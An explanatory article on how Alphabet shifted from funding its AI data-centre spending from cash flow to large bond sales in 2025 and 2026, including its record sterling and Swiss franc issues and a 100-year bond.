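# Alphabet's shift from cash-funded to debt-funded AI spending

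## How Alphabet paid for its growth before 2026

Alphabet Inc. is the American holding company that owns Google. Advertising brought in $294.7 billion of its $402.8 billion revenue in 2025, according to its *Form 10-K* for that year, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator. Google Cloud, which rents computing power and software to other organisations, brought in another $58.7 billion. Both businesses and Alphabet's Gemini artificial intelligence (AI) models run on data centres. Like Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, Alphabet is a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run computing at the largest scale.

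For most of its history, Alphabet paid for its data centres with cash from its business. In 2025 it began to borrow on a large scale, and in February 2026 it raised about $32 billion in bonds within two days.

### Cash flow and bonds

Operating cash flow is the cash a business produces in a period, before it buys any long-lived assets. Capital expenditure is the cash it spends on those assets, which at Alphabet are mostly servers, network equipment and data centres. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure.

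A company that collects $100 million from customers in a year and pays out $60 million in wages, supplies and tax has an operating cash flow of $40 million. If it buys $25 million of servers, it has $15 million of free cash flow, which it can save, hand to shareholders or use to repay debt. If it buys $50 million of servers the next year and its operating cash flow stays the same, its free cash flow falls to minus $10 million. It then has to cover that $10 million by using savings, selling new shares or borrowing.

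Capital spending lowers profit gradually, because accountants spread the cost of an asset over the years the company expects to use it (its useful life). The yearly charge is called depreciation. Servers that cost $25 million and last five years lower profit by $5 million a year, even though the company pays the full $25 million at the start. Alphabet's capital expenditure in 2025 was $91.4 billion and its depreciation was $21.1 billion, so most of the cost of that year's spending will reduce profit in later years.

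Companies usually borrow from investors by selling bonds, also called notes. The seller of a bond promises to repay a fixed sum (the face value, or principal) on a set date and to pay interest until then. The coupon is the fixed yearly interest as a percentage of face value, so a $1,000 bond with a 5% coupon pays $50 a year. The yield is the buyer's yearly return at the price paid. Someone who buys that bond for $980 a year before it falls due gets back $1,050, a yield of about 7.1%, though the coupon is still 5%. The spread is the difference, in percentage points, between the yield on a company's bond and the yield on a government bond due at about the same time. It is roughly the extra return investors ask for when lending to a company. Alphabet's notes are all senior unsecured notes, backed by the company's general promise to pay rather than by specific assets such as buildings or servers.

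### The years of self-funding

Alphabet's annual report (2021) contains cash flow statements for 2018 to 2020, and its later reports extend the series to 2025. The last column shows dividends and share buybacks (a company's purchases of its own shares).

| Year | Operating cash flow ($bn) | Capital expenditure ($bn) | Free cash flow ($bn) | Buybacks and dividends ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 48.0 | 25.1 | 22.8 | 9.1 |
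| 2019 | 54.5 | 23.5 | 31.0 | 18.4 |
| 2020 | 65.1 | 22.3 | 42.8 | 31.1 |
| 2021 | 91.7 | 24.6 | 67.0 | 50.3 |
| 2022 | 91.5 | 31.5 | 60.0 | 59.3 |
| 2023 | 101.7 | 32.3 | 69.5 | 61.5 |
| 2024 | 125.3 | 52.5 | 72.8 | 69.6 |
| 2025 | 164.7 | 91.4 | 73.3 | 55.8 |

From 2018 to 2024, Alphabet generated $578 billion of operating cash flow. It spent $212 billion on capital expenditure and $292 billion on buybacks, which left $74 billion. Between 2018 and 2021, capital expenditure barely changed while operating cash flow nearly doubled, and Alphabet returned most of the growing surplus to shareholders.

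From 2021 to 2024, Alphabet spent about 89% of its free cash flow on buybacks and, from 2024, dividends. Payments related to employees' share awards exceeded the remainder. Its cash and marketable securities (those it can readily sell) fell from $136.7 billion at the end of 2020 to $95.7 billion at the end of 2024. Alphabet could pay for a jump in construction by cutting buybacks, drawing down this reserve or borrowing. In 2025, it cut buybacks somewhat and borrowed a good deal.

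Alphabet had borrowed before, in modest amounts. Google's first bond sale, in May 2011, raised $3 billion, split equally among notes maturing in three, five and ten years. The money was for general corporate needs and to repay commercial paper, a form of short-term borrowing from investors (CNNMoney, *Google enters the bond market*, 2011). The rating agency Moody's graded the notes Aa2, its third-highest grade. Google held $35 billion of cash and securities at the time, and a fund manager told Treasury & Risk (2011) that this "big pile of cash" made people comfortable owning the debt.

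Before 2025, Alphabet's long-term debt rose most in 2020, from $4.6 billion to $13.9 billion. The company had almost ten times that much in cash and securities, and interest rates were very low. The 2020 notes still outstanding have coupons between 0.80% and 2.25%, and some are not due until 2060. At the end of 2025, Alphabet still owed $9 billion on the 2020 notes and $2 billion on notes it sold in 2016.

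Some of the gross borrowing figures in Alphabet's cash flow statements are much larger than its long-term debt. In 2022, Alphabet took in $52.9 billion from issuing debt but repaid $54.1 billion, and it ended the year with only $14.7 billion in long-term debt.

### The turn in 2025

Alphabet's capital expenditure rose from $32.3 billion in 2023 to $52.5 billion in 2024 and $91.4 billion in 2025. In April 2025 its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, still expected to spend about $75 billion that year, according to *The Book*, The DESK's bond market column. By November the forecast had risen to $91–93 billion.

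Free cash flow still held steady because operating cash flow grew by $39 billion. Most of that growth came from higher receipts from customers. A US law of July 2025 also helped by letting companies deduct domestic research costs immediately and depreciate eligible capital expenditure faster for tax purposes, which leaves them with more cash in the early years.

Alphabet sold notes in two rounds that year, each in dollars and euros. It priced the first round at the end of April and received the money in May.

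| Notes issued in 2025 | Amount | Average coupon | Average maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, dollars | $5.0bn | 4.89% | about 24 years |
| May, euros | €6.75bn | 3.31% | about 14 years |
| November, dollars | $17.5bn | 4.92% | about 20 years |
| November, euros | €6.5bn | 3.44% | about 16 years |

(The averages for the November dollar notes leave out $500 million of floating-rate notes, on which the interest changes every quarter with a market rate.)

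The dollar notes came to $22.5 billion and the euro notes to about $15.6 billion at the year-end exchange rate. Together, they total more than three times the face value of all the long-term notes Alphabet had outstanding a year earlier. The new debt also carries higher interest rates than the old, with average coupons on the dollar notes more than twice the highest coupon on the remaining 2020 notes.

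The spring sale included Alphabet's first euro notes. *Alphabet in $5 Billion and Inaugural €6.75 Billion Offering* (2025), an announcement by Cleary Gottlieb, which represented the company, lists four sets of dollar notes, the longest due in 2065. Orders for the euro notes passed €30 billion, according to The DESK. The euro notes had lower coupons than the dollar notes, but the lower rate is not simply a saving, since Alphabet has to pay it in euros. Alphabet has plenty of euros, as Europe, the Middle East and Africa supply 29% of its revenue. It also lists foreign-currency debt among the tools it uses to offset exchange-rate risk.

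In November 2025 Alphabet borrowed for longer terms. Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in $17.5 Billion Offering and €6.5 Billion Offering* (2025) gives 6 November as the closing date for both sales. The dollar notes came in eight parts maturing in three to 50 years, the last in 2075. Orders for them reached about $90 billion, roughly five times the amount on sale, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, *Alphabet sells US$25bil bonds* (2025). In such a sale, banks propose a spread, collect orders, and lower the spread if demand is strong enough. The spread on the 50-year notes fell from 1.35 percentage points to 1.07, which saves Alphabet $2.8 million a year over the life of the notes for every $1 billion borrowed.

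Other technology companies were borrowing at the same time. Oracle had issued $18 billion of bonds in September, and Meta sold $30 billion the week before Alphabet's November sale. Axios' *Google and Big Tech are on a borrowing spree to fund AI* (2026) cited a count by the data firm PitchBook that put hyperscaler bonds at about $60 billion over the last three months of 2025. The Star reported a Morgan Stanley forecast that the hyperscalers as a group would spend about $3 trillion on infrastructure by 2028 and could cover about half of it from cash flow. Alphabet's own operating cash flow in 2025 was 1.8 times its capital expenditure.

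### The balance sheet on 31 December 2025

At the end of 2025, Alphabet had $46.5 billion in long-term debt, up from $10.9 billion a year earlier. Another $2.0 billion of notes was due within a year, but the company held $126.8 billion in cash and marketable securities.

Alphabet's net cash (cash and marketable securities minus debt) was therefore about $78 billion, compared with about $81 billion a year before. Both figures include its shares in listed companies, worth about $6 billion in the later figure, but exclude its much larger stakes in private ones. Debt had more than tripled, but net cash barely changed because Alphabet's cash and marketable securities rose by $31.2 billion in 2025, almost as much as the $32.1 billion it borrowed, net of repayments.

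Alphabet could have built its 2025 data centres and paid its shareholders the same amounts without new debt, though it would have ended the year with a smaller reserve. Its free cash flow after all capital expenditure was $73.3 billion, which exceeded buybacks and dividends by $17.5 billion, so it is hard to argue that debt paid for the data centres. Nobody can trace a particular bond to a particular building, because money is interchangeable and Alphabet said only that the notes were for "general corporate purposes".

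Alphabet had large bills to meet from the reserve. It had agreed to buy Wiz, a cloud security company, for $32.0 billion in cash, and Intersect, which develops data centres and energy supply, for $4.8 billion in cash and the assumption of its debts. It expected to complete both purchases in 2026. It also had $149.1 billion of purchase commitments and similar obligations, of which $113.0 billion were short-term and mostly for technical infrastructure and inventory.

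The debt was not a strain at that point. Interest expense in 2025 was $736 million, while Alphabet earned $4.3 billion of interest on its own holdings. Most of the new notes had been outstanding for under two months, so a full year's interest will be higher. Of the $49.1 billion in face value, $36.1 billion falls due after 2030. Alphabet also had $10 billion of undrawn bank credit lines and a programme to issue up to $25 billion of commercial paper, with none outstanding.

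### The forecast of 4 February 2026

Alphabet reported its 2025 results on 4 February 2026 and forecast capital expenditure of $175–185 billion for 2026. The midpoint is about double the 2025 figure, and Alphabet has since raised the forecast.

In the official transcript, Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), Ashkenazi said about 60% of the money would go on servers and 40% on data centres and network equipment, much the same split as in 2025. She put the life of a building at 40 years or more, but servers wear out or go out of date far sooner. The new capacity would serve model development at Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI research laboratory, as well as Google's consumer and advertising products, cloud customers and some of the smaller ventures that Alphabet calls Other Bets. Cloud would get just over half of the computing power for machine learning.

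Alphabet justified spending so much by saying that customers were already waiting. Google Cloud's backlog of contracted but undelivered business had grown 55% in three months to $240 billion. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, expected to be short of capacity throughout the year, and said that capacity in 2026 depended mainly on what Alphabet had spent in earlier years. At the end of 2025, Alphabet had $78.6 billion of assets not yet in service, such as half-built data centres. These made up almost a third of the net value of its property and equipment.

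Even the lower end of the capital expenditure forecast was more than all of Alphabet's operating cash flow in 2025. If operating cash flow grew by 31% in 2026, as it had in 2025, it would reach about $217 billion. Capital expenditure of $180 billion would leave about $37 billion, and buybacks and dividends at the 2025 level would cost $56 billion. Alphabet would then be about $19 billion short before paying for Wiz and Intersect. If operating cash flow didn't grow, the shortfall would be about $71 billion. The reserve could cover either shortfall for a year, but hardly for several years in a row.

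Alphabet could free some cash by buying back fewer shares, and it had begun to do so. It spent $5.5 billion on buybacks in the last quarter of 2025, down from an average of about $13 billion a quarter in the previous three.

On the call, Mark Shmulik, an analyst at Bernstein, asked whether Alphabet worked towards a target for operating income or free cash flow when it decided how much to invest. Ashkenazi named no target, but said the company weighed expected returns, cash flow and the balance sheet, and wanted to invest "in a fiscally responsible way" that kept "a very healthy financial position". Asked about efficiency, she said savings inside the company would free up more capital to invest. Alphabet's annual report, which its auditor signed the same day, listed financing activities, along with existing cash and operations, among the sources the company expected to cover its needs. Nobody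 on the call mentioned a bond sale, but Alphabet held one the following Monday.

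## The February 2026 bond sale

On 9 February 2026, Alphabet sold $20 billion of notes, its largest dollar bond sale up to then. The next day it sold £5.5 billion of notes, including one due in 2126, and 3.055 billion Swiss francs of notes. It had never sold bonds in either currency before.

### How the sale ran

A large company can sell bonds within a day because it does most of the paperwork beforehand. Alphabet had filed a general prospectus with the US securities regulator in April 2025, so for each new sale it only had to add a supplement with the terms. Alphabet's *Preliminary Prospectus Supplement* (2026) for the sterling notes has blanks for the amounts, interest rates and due dates because the company had not yet set them. Alphabet had also filed its annual report on 5 February, so buyers had up-to-date accounts.

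Six banks, including Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and J.P. Morgan, led the dollar sale, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in $20 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026). Banks in this role, called underwriters, buy the notes from the company, resell them to investors and keep a small margin.

On the morning of a sale, the banks tell investors which maturities are on offer and roughly what spread to expect. The first spread is usually generous, to draw in orders. At 10:30 a.m. in New York, Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Looks to Raise About $15 Billion From US Bond Sale* (2026) reported that Alphabet planned to raise about $15 billion in up to seven parts. The first spread on the longest notes, due in 2066, was about 1.2 percentage points.

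Investors reply with the amount they want to buy and sometimes the lowest spread they would accept. If orders far exceed the amount on sale, the company can lower the spread or sell more notes. Alphabet did both. Orders peaked at more than $100 billion, and the spread on the 2066 notes fell to 0.95 points, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Set to Raise $20 Billion From US Dollar Bond Sale* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Embarks on Global Bond Spree to Fund Record Spending* (2026) reported that Alphabet had raised its $20 billion by late afternoon, with one of the largest order books ever.

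Finally, the banks add each spread to the current yield on a US government bond (a Treasury) of similar maturity to get the yield on the new notes. They set the coupon at or just below that yield. Alphabet's ten-year notes had a spread of 0.63 percentage points and a coupon of 4.80%, which implies a Treasury yield of about 4.2%. The dollar and sterling sales both closed on 13 February, according to Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2026).

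The cut from 1.2 points to 0.95 saves Alphabet about $4.4 million a year on the $1.75 billion of 2066 notes, or $175 million over 40 years. This overstates the value of the strong demand, because banks tend to set the opening figure, here 1.2 points, high.

The order total is also less impressive than it looks. Investors who expect to receive only a fraction of what they ask for tend to ask for more than they want, and some drop out as the spread falls. Orders of five times the amount on sale weren't unusual for this kind of borrower. Alphabet's dollar notes in November and a recent $25 billion sale by Oracle had drawn about the same multiple. Oracle's sale attracted $129 billion of orders, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Sells Almost $32 Billion Bonds as Tech Races to Fund AI* (2026).

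### The seven dollar notes

The spreads in this table come from MNI's *PIPELINE* (2026), a market bulletin, and the amounts and coupons come from Cleary Gottlieb. The yearly interest is the amount multiplied by the coupon.

| Due | Amount ($bn) | Coupon | Spread (percentage points) | Yearly interest ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 2.50 | 3.700% | 0.27 | 92.5 |
| 2031 | 3.00 | 4.100% | 0.43 | 123.0 |
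| 2033 | 3.00 | 4.400% | 0.53 | 132.0 |
| 2036 | 4.25 | 4.800% | 0.63 | 204.0 |
| 2046 | 1.50 | 5.500% | 0.75 | 82.5 |
| 2056 | 4.00 | 5.650% | 0.83 | 226.0 |
| 2066 | 1.75 | 5.750% | 0.95 | 100.6 |
| Total or average | 20.00 | 4.80% | 0.62 | 960.6 |

Most of this interest, about $840 million a year, reflects the general level of dollar interest rates. Alphabet's average spread of 0.62 points on $20 billion adds about $123 million a year. General rates also account for most of the increase in coupons on the longer notes. The coupon rises by 2.05 points between the 2029 and 2066 notes, while the spread rises by only 0.68 points.

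If Alphabet leaves all seven notes outstanding until maturity, it will pay about $16.3 billion in interest. The two longest notes, due in 2056 and 2066, make up 29% of the principal but account for about two-thirds of that interest.

Thermo Fisher, which makes laboratory equipment, sold $3.8 billion of notes on the same day. MNI lists its spreads at 0.47 percentage points on five-year notes, 0.62 on seven-year and 0.70 on ten-year, a little above Alphabet's. Both companies paid 0.75 on 20-year notes. The gap is surprisingly small given how much cash Alphabet has. One possible reason is the amount of debt technology companies were selling, which Bloomberg reported had begun to worry some bond investors.

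The buyers also accepted loose terms. Many loan contracts contain covenants, which are promises by the borrower to keep its debts or other financial measures within limits. Alphabet warned investors that the contract behind its notes does not require it to meet any financial ratios and does not limit new borrowing, dividends or share buybacks. The buyers are relying on the strength of the business and on Alphabet's wish to borrow again.

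The bondholders are lending to Alphabet Inc., the holding company, but most of the business belongs to Google and other subsidiaries. If the group failed, the subsidiaries' creditors would have a claim on the subsidiaries' assets before the bondholders did. This mattered little at the end of 2025, when the subsidiaries had no long-term debt and about $2.5 billion of finance leases (leases that accountants treat much like debt). But the bond contract does not stop the subsidiaries from borrowing more.

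Alphabet can repay the notes early, but it would gain little by doing so. If it repays the sterling notes due in 2029 before their final month, it must pay either their face value or the present value of the remaining payments, whichever is higher, discounting those payments at the yield on a comparable UK government bond plus 0.10 percentage points. Alphabet sold these notes at a spread of 0.45 percentage points, so repaying them immediately would have cost about 1% more than it had raised. If interest rates fall, the present value rises, and the higher price cancels most of the savings from replacing the notes with lower-rate debt.

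### The sterling and franc notes

Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Record Inaugural £5.5 Billion and CHF 3.055 Billion Bonds Issuances* (2026) lists five notes in each currency.

| Sterling notes | Coupon | Franc notes | Coupon |
|---|---|---|---|
| £750m due 2029 | 4.125% | CHF 905m due 2029 | 0.4270% |
| £1,250m due 2032 | 4.625% | CHF 700m due 2032 | 0.8900% |
| £1,250m due 2041 | 5.500% | CHF 575m due 2036 | 1.2525% |
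| £1,250m due 2058 | 5.875% | CHF 455m due 2041 | 1.5823% |
| £1,000m due 2126 | 6.125% | CHF 420m due 2051 | 1.8675% |

The sterling notes have an average coupon of 5.31% and an average maturity of 31 years, according to Alphabet's first-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026). The franc notes average 1.06% and 10 years. Without the 100-year note, the average maturity of the sterling notes would be about 15 years, the same as for the dollar notes.

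Each sale was the largest by any company in its currency. The sterling sale far exceeded the previous record, National Grid's £3 billion in 2016, while the franc sale only just passed the CHF 3 billion raised by the drug company Roche, Bloomberg reported. Alphabet registered the sterling notes with the US regulator but not the franc notes, which it offered to the public in Switzerland and privately in some other countries outside the United States. It expected to receive the franc proceeds around 3 March.

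Accounts of the sale give slightly different totals. At the exchange rates of the time, the sterling notes were worth about $7.5 billion and the franc notes about $4.0 billion, bringing the total with the dollar notes to $31.5 billion. Bloomberg rounded this up to "almost $32 billion". Semafor's *Google goes long with 100-year bond* (2026) gave the total as "nearly $32 billion", though it put the foreign-currency notes at $11.5 billion. By 31 March the dollar had strengthened, and Alphabet's accounts listed the notes at $31.1 billion. Alphabet's cash flow statement for the quarter shows $31.4 billion from issuing debt, after costs, nearly all of it from this sale.

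### Why Alphabet borrowed in three currencies

British pension funds pay pensions in pounds, so they want investments that pay in pounds and may have little use for dollar notes. A company that sells notes in sterling can reach lenders it otherwise couldn't. British pension funds and insurers also like long maturities because their obligations stretch decades ahead, so companies often choose sterling for long-term borrowing. Alphabet aimed its sterling notes at professional investors, with a minimum purchase of £100,000.

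Alphabet also had reason to limit its borrowing in dollars. Oracle had sold its $25 billion of bonds in the dollar market about a week earlier. In November, Amazon had followed Meta with its first bond sale in three years, according to Axios. Morgan Stanley expected the hyperscalers to borrow $400 billion in 2026, up from $165 billion in 2025. Many fund managers limit how much of any one company's debt they hold, so Alphabet would probably have had to offer a higher spread to sell another $11.5 billion in dollars. If that had added 0.1 percentage points to the rate on all $31.5 billion of notes, Alphabet would have paid about $31 million more in interest a year.

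The euro market had become less of an alternative because Alphabet was already its biggest borrower in 2025. Andrea Seminara, who runs the London hedge fund Redhedge, expected the other hyperscalers to seek out new markets too. "They need to issue more so they are testing everything," Seminara told Bloomberg.

Lower borrowing costs do not seem to have been the reason Alphabet borrowed in sterling. It paid a spread of 0.45 points over UK government bonds on its three-year sterling notes, and 0.27 points over US government bonds on its three-year dollar notes. The comparison is rough because the two spreads are measured against different governments' bonds.

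Foreign debt can also offset currency risk. When a foreign currency falls, the assets that Alphabet's subsidiaries hold in that currency are worth fewer dollars in its accounts, but the dollar value of any debt in the same currency falls too. For example, if a British subsidiary has net assets of £1 billion and Alphabet owes £1 billion of sterling notes, a fall in the pound from $1.36 to $1.33 reduces the dollar value of both by $30 million.

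A company can formally designate debt for this purpose as a net investment hedge. Gains and losses on the debt then bypass profit and go directly into shareholders' equity, where the company also records changes in the dollar value of its subsidiaries. Without the designation, the debt could make profit fluctuate with exchange rates, unless other contracts offset the effect.

At the end of 2025, Alphabet had designated $15.4 billion of foreign-currency debt, close to the total of its euro notes, as a hedge against falls in the dollar value of its foreign subsidiaries. By the end of March 2026, the designated debt had grown by $4.2 billion to $19.6 billion, while Alphabet had added about $11.1 billion of sterling and franc notes. Hedging therefore explains only part of the foreign borrowing. The designated debt produced a gain of $440 million in the first quarter as the dollar rose, which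 offset part of the fall in the subsidiaries' dollar value. After all such hedges and tax, a net loss of $326 million remained.

### Why the franc notes are not simply cheaper

The franc notes' average coupon of 1.06% looks cheap beside the 4.80% on the ten-year dollar notes. Alphabet also sold ten-year notes in francs, which allows a direct comparison. If each ten-year issue raised $1 billion, at an exchange rate of $1.30 per franc, the dollar notes would cost $48 million a year in interest. The franc notes would have a face value of CHF 769 million and cost CHF 9.6 million a year, or $12.5 million at that exchange rate. Alphabet would appear to save $35.5 million a year.

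However, it owes francs, and if the franc rises, every payment takes more dollars. If a loan in francs has a coupon *c* and the franc rises by a steady fraction *g* each year, the yearly cost of the loan in dollars is

(1 + *c*) × (1 + *g*) − 1.

With a coupon of 1.2525%, the annual cost in dollars is 4.80% when the franc's yearly rise, *g*, is about 3.5%. At that pace the franc would climb from $1.30 to about $1.83 in ten years. Alphabet would have paid less interest until then, but it would need about $1.41 billion to repay the $1 billion it borrowed. The franc notes would be more expensive if the franc rose faster, while a slower rise would leave Alphabet with some of the saving.

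Alphabet could remove this uncertainty with forward contracts, which fix today the price at which it will buy francs later. But forward prices reflect the difference in interest rates. If they didn't, a bank could borrow francs at 1%, lend the money in dollars at over 4% and use a forward contract to lock in a profit without currency risk. Banks competing for such trades push up the forward price of the franc until the profit is nearly gone. A fully hedged franc loan therefore costs about as much as a dollar loan, apart from small differences in the spreads investors ask for and in the price of the hedge.

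A rise in the franc against the dollar would make the loan more costly even if Alphabet paid the interest out of Swiss revenue, because it could otherwise have exchanged those francs for more dollars. Conversely, a sterling loan with a coupon above the dollar rate isn't necessarily more expensive than a dollar loan, because the pound could fall.

### The interest bill and the use of the money

At the exchange rates of the sale, the February notes cost Alphabet about $1.4 billion a year.

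| Currency | Amount | Value in dollars | Average coupon | Average maturity | Yearly interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US dollars | $20.0bn | $20.0bn | 4.80% | 15 years | $961m |
| Sterling | £5.5bn | $7.5bn | 5.31% | 31 years | $398m |
| Swiss francs | CHF 3.055bn | $4.0bn | 1.06% | 10 years | $42m |
| All notes | | $31.5bn | 4.45% | 18 years | $1.4bn |

Alphabet's borrowing cost is slightly higher than the coupons because it paid bank fees and sold some notes for a little less than face value. Alphabet puts the effective rates on the dollar notes at 3.93% to 5.84%, compared with coupons of 3.70% to 5.75%.

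The yearly bill is nearly twice Alphabet's interest expense in 2025, but less than 1% of that year's operating cash flow. Alphabet earned about the same sum, $1.38 billion, in interest on its holdings in the first quarter of 2026 alone.

The stated purpose of all three sales was "general corporate purposes, which may include the repayment of outstanding debt". That wording lets Alphabet spend the money on almost anything. Press reports reasonably linked the sale to AI, because it came only days after the capital expenditure forecast. But Alphabet also had $2 billion of old notes due in 2026, and in March it completed its purchases of Wiz and Intersect. It spent $33.6 billion in cash on acquisitions and intangible assets that quarter, slightly more than the new notes raised.

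## The 100-year bond

Alphabet sold £5.5 billion of sterling notes on 10 February 2026, including a £1 billion century bond, which repays its principal after 100 years, in 2126. Bloomberg reported that no technology company had sold a century bond since the dot-com era. Early reports put the note at £750 million with orders above £5.75 billion, according to TechRepublic's *Alphabet Launches Rare 100-Year Bond to Fund Massive AI Push* (2026). City AM's *Google’s 100-year bond ‘plays into’ AI bubble fears* reported that orders eventually reached £9.5 billion.

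The note drew most of the commentary but supplied only about 4% of the money Alphabet raised in those two days. Its annual interest is £61.25 million, or about $83 million, which Alphabet's business produced in cash every four and a half hours in 2025.

### Coupon and yield

Press reports gave the bond's yield as 6.05%, which is below its 6.125% coupon. That looks like a mistake. TMTPost's *Alphabet百年债首次跌破面值九成，超大规模云服务商债券信用利差走阔* reports that Alphabet sold the bond slightly below face value, which would make the yield higher than the coupon.

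The explanation lies mostly in how often the interest compounds. Alphabet pays interest on this note once a year, starting in 2027. UK government bonds (gilts) pay twice a year, and investors quote their yields as twice the return over six months. The note's yield was about 0.70 percentage points above that of the 30-year gilt, City AM reported, and the 6.05% appears to follow the gilt convention. A return of 3.025% every six months comes to

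1.03025² − 1 = 6.14% a year,

which is just above the coupon. At that yield the note is worth £99.73 per £100 of face value, which fits the report of a small discount. If Alphabet had sold the note at exactly face value, the half-yearly figure would have been 6.03%. Compounding therefore lowers the quoted yield by 0.09 points, and the discount raises it by about 0.02.

### What a payment in 2126 is worth today

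The price of a bond is the present value of everything it will pay. For a bond with face value *F*, a yearly interest payment *C*, *n* years to run and a yield *y*, the price is

*P* = (*C* / *y*) × (1 − 1 / (1 + *y*)ⁿ) + *F* / (1 + *y*)ⁿ.

The first part is the value of the interest and the second is the value of the principal. Over 100 years at 6.125%, money grows about 382-fold, so the £1 billion due in 2126 is worth only £2.6 million today. Interest makes up the other 99.7% of the price, and most of that value comes from the early payments.

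| Interest paid in the first | Share of the note's price |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 45% |
| 20 years | 70% |
| 30 years | 83% |
| 40 years | 91% |
| 50 years | 95% |

The distant repayment also has little effect on how the price responds to interest rates. The usual measure is modified duration, roughly the percentage by which a bond's price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. For a bond that trades at face value and pays once a year, it is

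(1 − 1 / (1 + *y*)ⁿ) / *y*.

The century bond has a modified duration of 16.3, almost the same as a perpetual bond paying 6.125%. Alphabet's 40-year dollar notes have a modified duration of 15.6, partly because of their lower coupon of 5.750%. A 40-year sterling note at 6.125% would have a duration of 14.8. Compared with either 40-year note, the century bond's extra 60 years add no more than a tenth to interest-rate risk.

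Modified duration is accurate only for small changes in yield. If the yield rises from 6.125% to 7.125%, the price falls 14% to £85.98 per £100, but if the yield drops to 5.125%, the price rises 19% to £119.38. This asymmetry, called convexity, favours the holder.

By 22 July 2026 the note had lost more than 7% of its value, according to Lyon (2026) in *Milestone Alphabet century bond already under pressure*. Lyon attributed the fall to higher inflation expectations after the outbreak of war with Iran and to doubts about the hyperscalers' future earnings. TMTPost reported that the price fell below 90 for the first time on 23 July, to 89.978. That price implies a yield of about 6.8% with yearly compounding, two-thirds of a percentage point higher than at the sale.

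Gilt yields have since risen. The 30-year yield touched about 5.9% on 1 September (Xinhua, 2026, *UK 30-year government bond yield hits highest level since 1998*) and set another 28-year high on 7 October (Milliken, 2026, *UK 30-year gilt yields hit 28-year high in global selloff*). The note was worth less in October than in July unless its spread narrowed. Alphabet borrowed before rates rose, and it still owes the same payments.

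### Why pension funds and insurers buy

When yields fall, the present value of a pension fund's obligations rises. Suppose a fund's obligations are worth £100 million today and are as sensitive to yields as the century bond. If yields fall by one percentage point, the obligations rise to about £119 million. A fund with £100 million in cash would then be about £19 million short, but if it had held £100 million of the bond instead, the bond's gain would roughly match the increase in obligations.

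The bond helps protect a pension fund whether interest rates rise or fall. When gilt yields rose in 2026, the bond lost value, but so did the fund's pension obligations. The fund doesn't need to owe pensions in 2126 for this to work, as long as its obligations respond to interest rates in a similar way. The match is weaker when the bond's price falls because investors want a higher spread from Alphabet in particular.

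GlobalCapital's *What Alphabet's 100 year bond tells us about the credit cycle* (2026) describes a shortage of long-dated company debt in sterling. Before Alphabet, only Oxford University, the Wellcome Trust and the French energy company EDF had sold 100-year bonds in sterling.

Some funds also bought because their managers are judged against an index of sterling bonds, and Alphabet's £5.5 billion quickly became a large part of it. A trader quoted in City AM's *Will Alphabet’s century bond start a new trend?* said investors needed to own some of the notes to avoid straying too far from the index. Others may have hoped to sell at a quick profit, but Greg Venizelos, a strategist at the wealth manager St James's Place, said the note was not trading at a notable premium after the sale. He therefore called demand "solid rather than exceptional". If investors had really wanted another £8.5 billion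 of the note, they would probably have pushed the price up.

### What Alphabet gains

The century bond fixes Alphabet's interest rate on £1 billion for 100 years, which protects it from having to refinance at very high rates. It costs a modest £2.5 million a year more than borrowing the same amount through the 32-year notes in the same sale, which have a coupon of 5.875%. With the shorter notes, though, Alphabet would have had to borrow again in 2058 for the remaining 68 years. With future payments discounted at 6%, the century bond works out cheaper only if the interest rate on that new loan would have been above about 7.5%.

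Inflation could also help Alphabet, but only if it turns out higher than lenders expect. Michael Brown, an analyst at the broker Pepperstone, suggested in Global Finance's *Alphabet Taps Debt Markets With 100-Year Issuance* that Alphabet may expect the real value of its repayments to fall. That value will almost certainly fall, since after a century of 2.5% inflation, £100 would buy what £8.46 buys today. But the coupon already compensates lenders for the inflation they expect.

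Lale Akoner of the trading platform eToro, quoted in MoneyWeek's *Alphabet 'is planning a 100-year bond'*, argued that Alphabet passes some of the uncertainty about AI returns on to investors. Bondholders share that risk only if returns are bad enough to stop Alphabet from paying them. If the data centres earn less than Alphabet hoped but it can still pay, it owes the same £61.25 million a year and its shareholders bear the loss.

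Alphabet can repay this note early on the same basis as the sterling notes due in 2029, but at a far higher cost, because the payments run for so much longer. If the discount rate is the gilt yield plus 0.15 points, for instance, repaying the note on the day of the sale would have cost about £110 per £100 of face value. Disney could repay its 1993 century bond after 30 years at a small premium, and did so in 2023 at $103 per $100, according to *Study*, by the blogger findvalue23. Until the final months of its own note, Alphabet has the right to repay it at face value only if a change in US tax law obliges it to make extra payments to the lenders.

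Lenders have few rights to demand early repayment, and a takeover of Alphabet by another company does not give them one. Alphabet does not have to set money aside to repay the bond in 2126. If sterling is no longer used for international settlements, Alphabet will pay in dollars.

### The argument from precedent

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, compared Alphabet with Motorola. In a post reproduced on Slashdot, he wrote that Motorola sold a 100-year bond in 1997, "the last year Motorola was considered a big deal". At the start of that year, it was among the 25 largest US companies by market value and by revenue. According to Interactive Brokers, Motorola later split up, and its phone business went to Google in 2012 and then to the Chinese computer maker Lenovo.

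Motorola's decline is a good warning to shareholders, but its century bond still pays interest, according to findvalue23, so the decline did not stop lenders from getting what they were promised.

A broader objection is that few companies last long enough to repay a 100-year bond. Song Jin Lee, a credit strategist at HSBC, told Bloomberg that the AI industry was hard to predict even five years ahead, and that the ranking of companies within it was especially uncertain. GlobalCapital cites an estimate by the accounting firm EY that S&P 500 companies last 15 years on average, and Google is 27 years old. GIS UK's *The 100 Year AI Bet* counts 38 US companies that have issued century bonds since 1990, of which only 17 still have publicly traded shares.

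These figures overstate the danger to lenders. A company can leave an index or the stock market without missing a payment, often because a larger company buys it and takes on its debt. BellSouth, a telephone company that sold a century bond in the 1990s, left the stock market when AT&T bought it in 2006.

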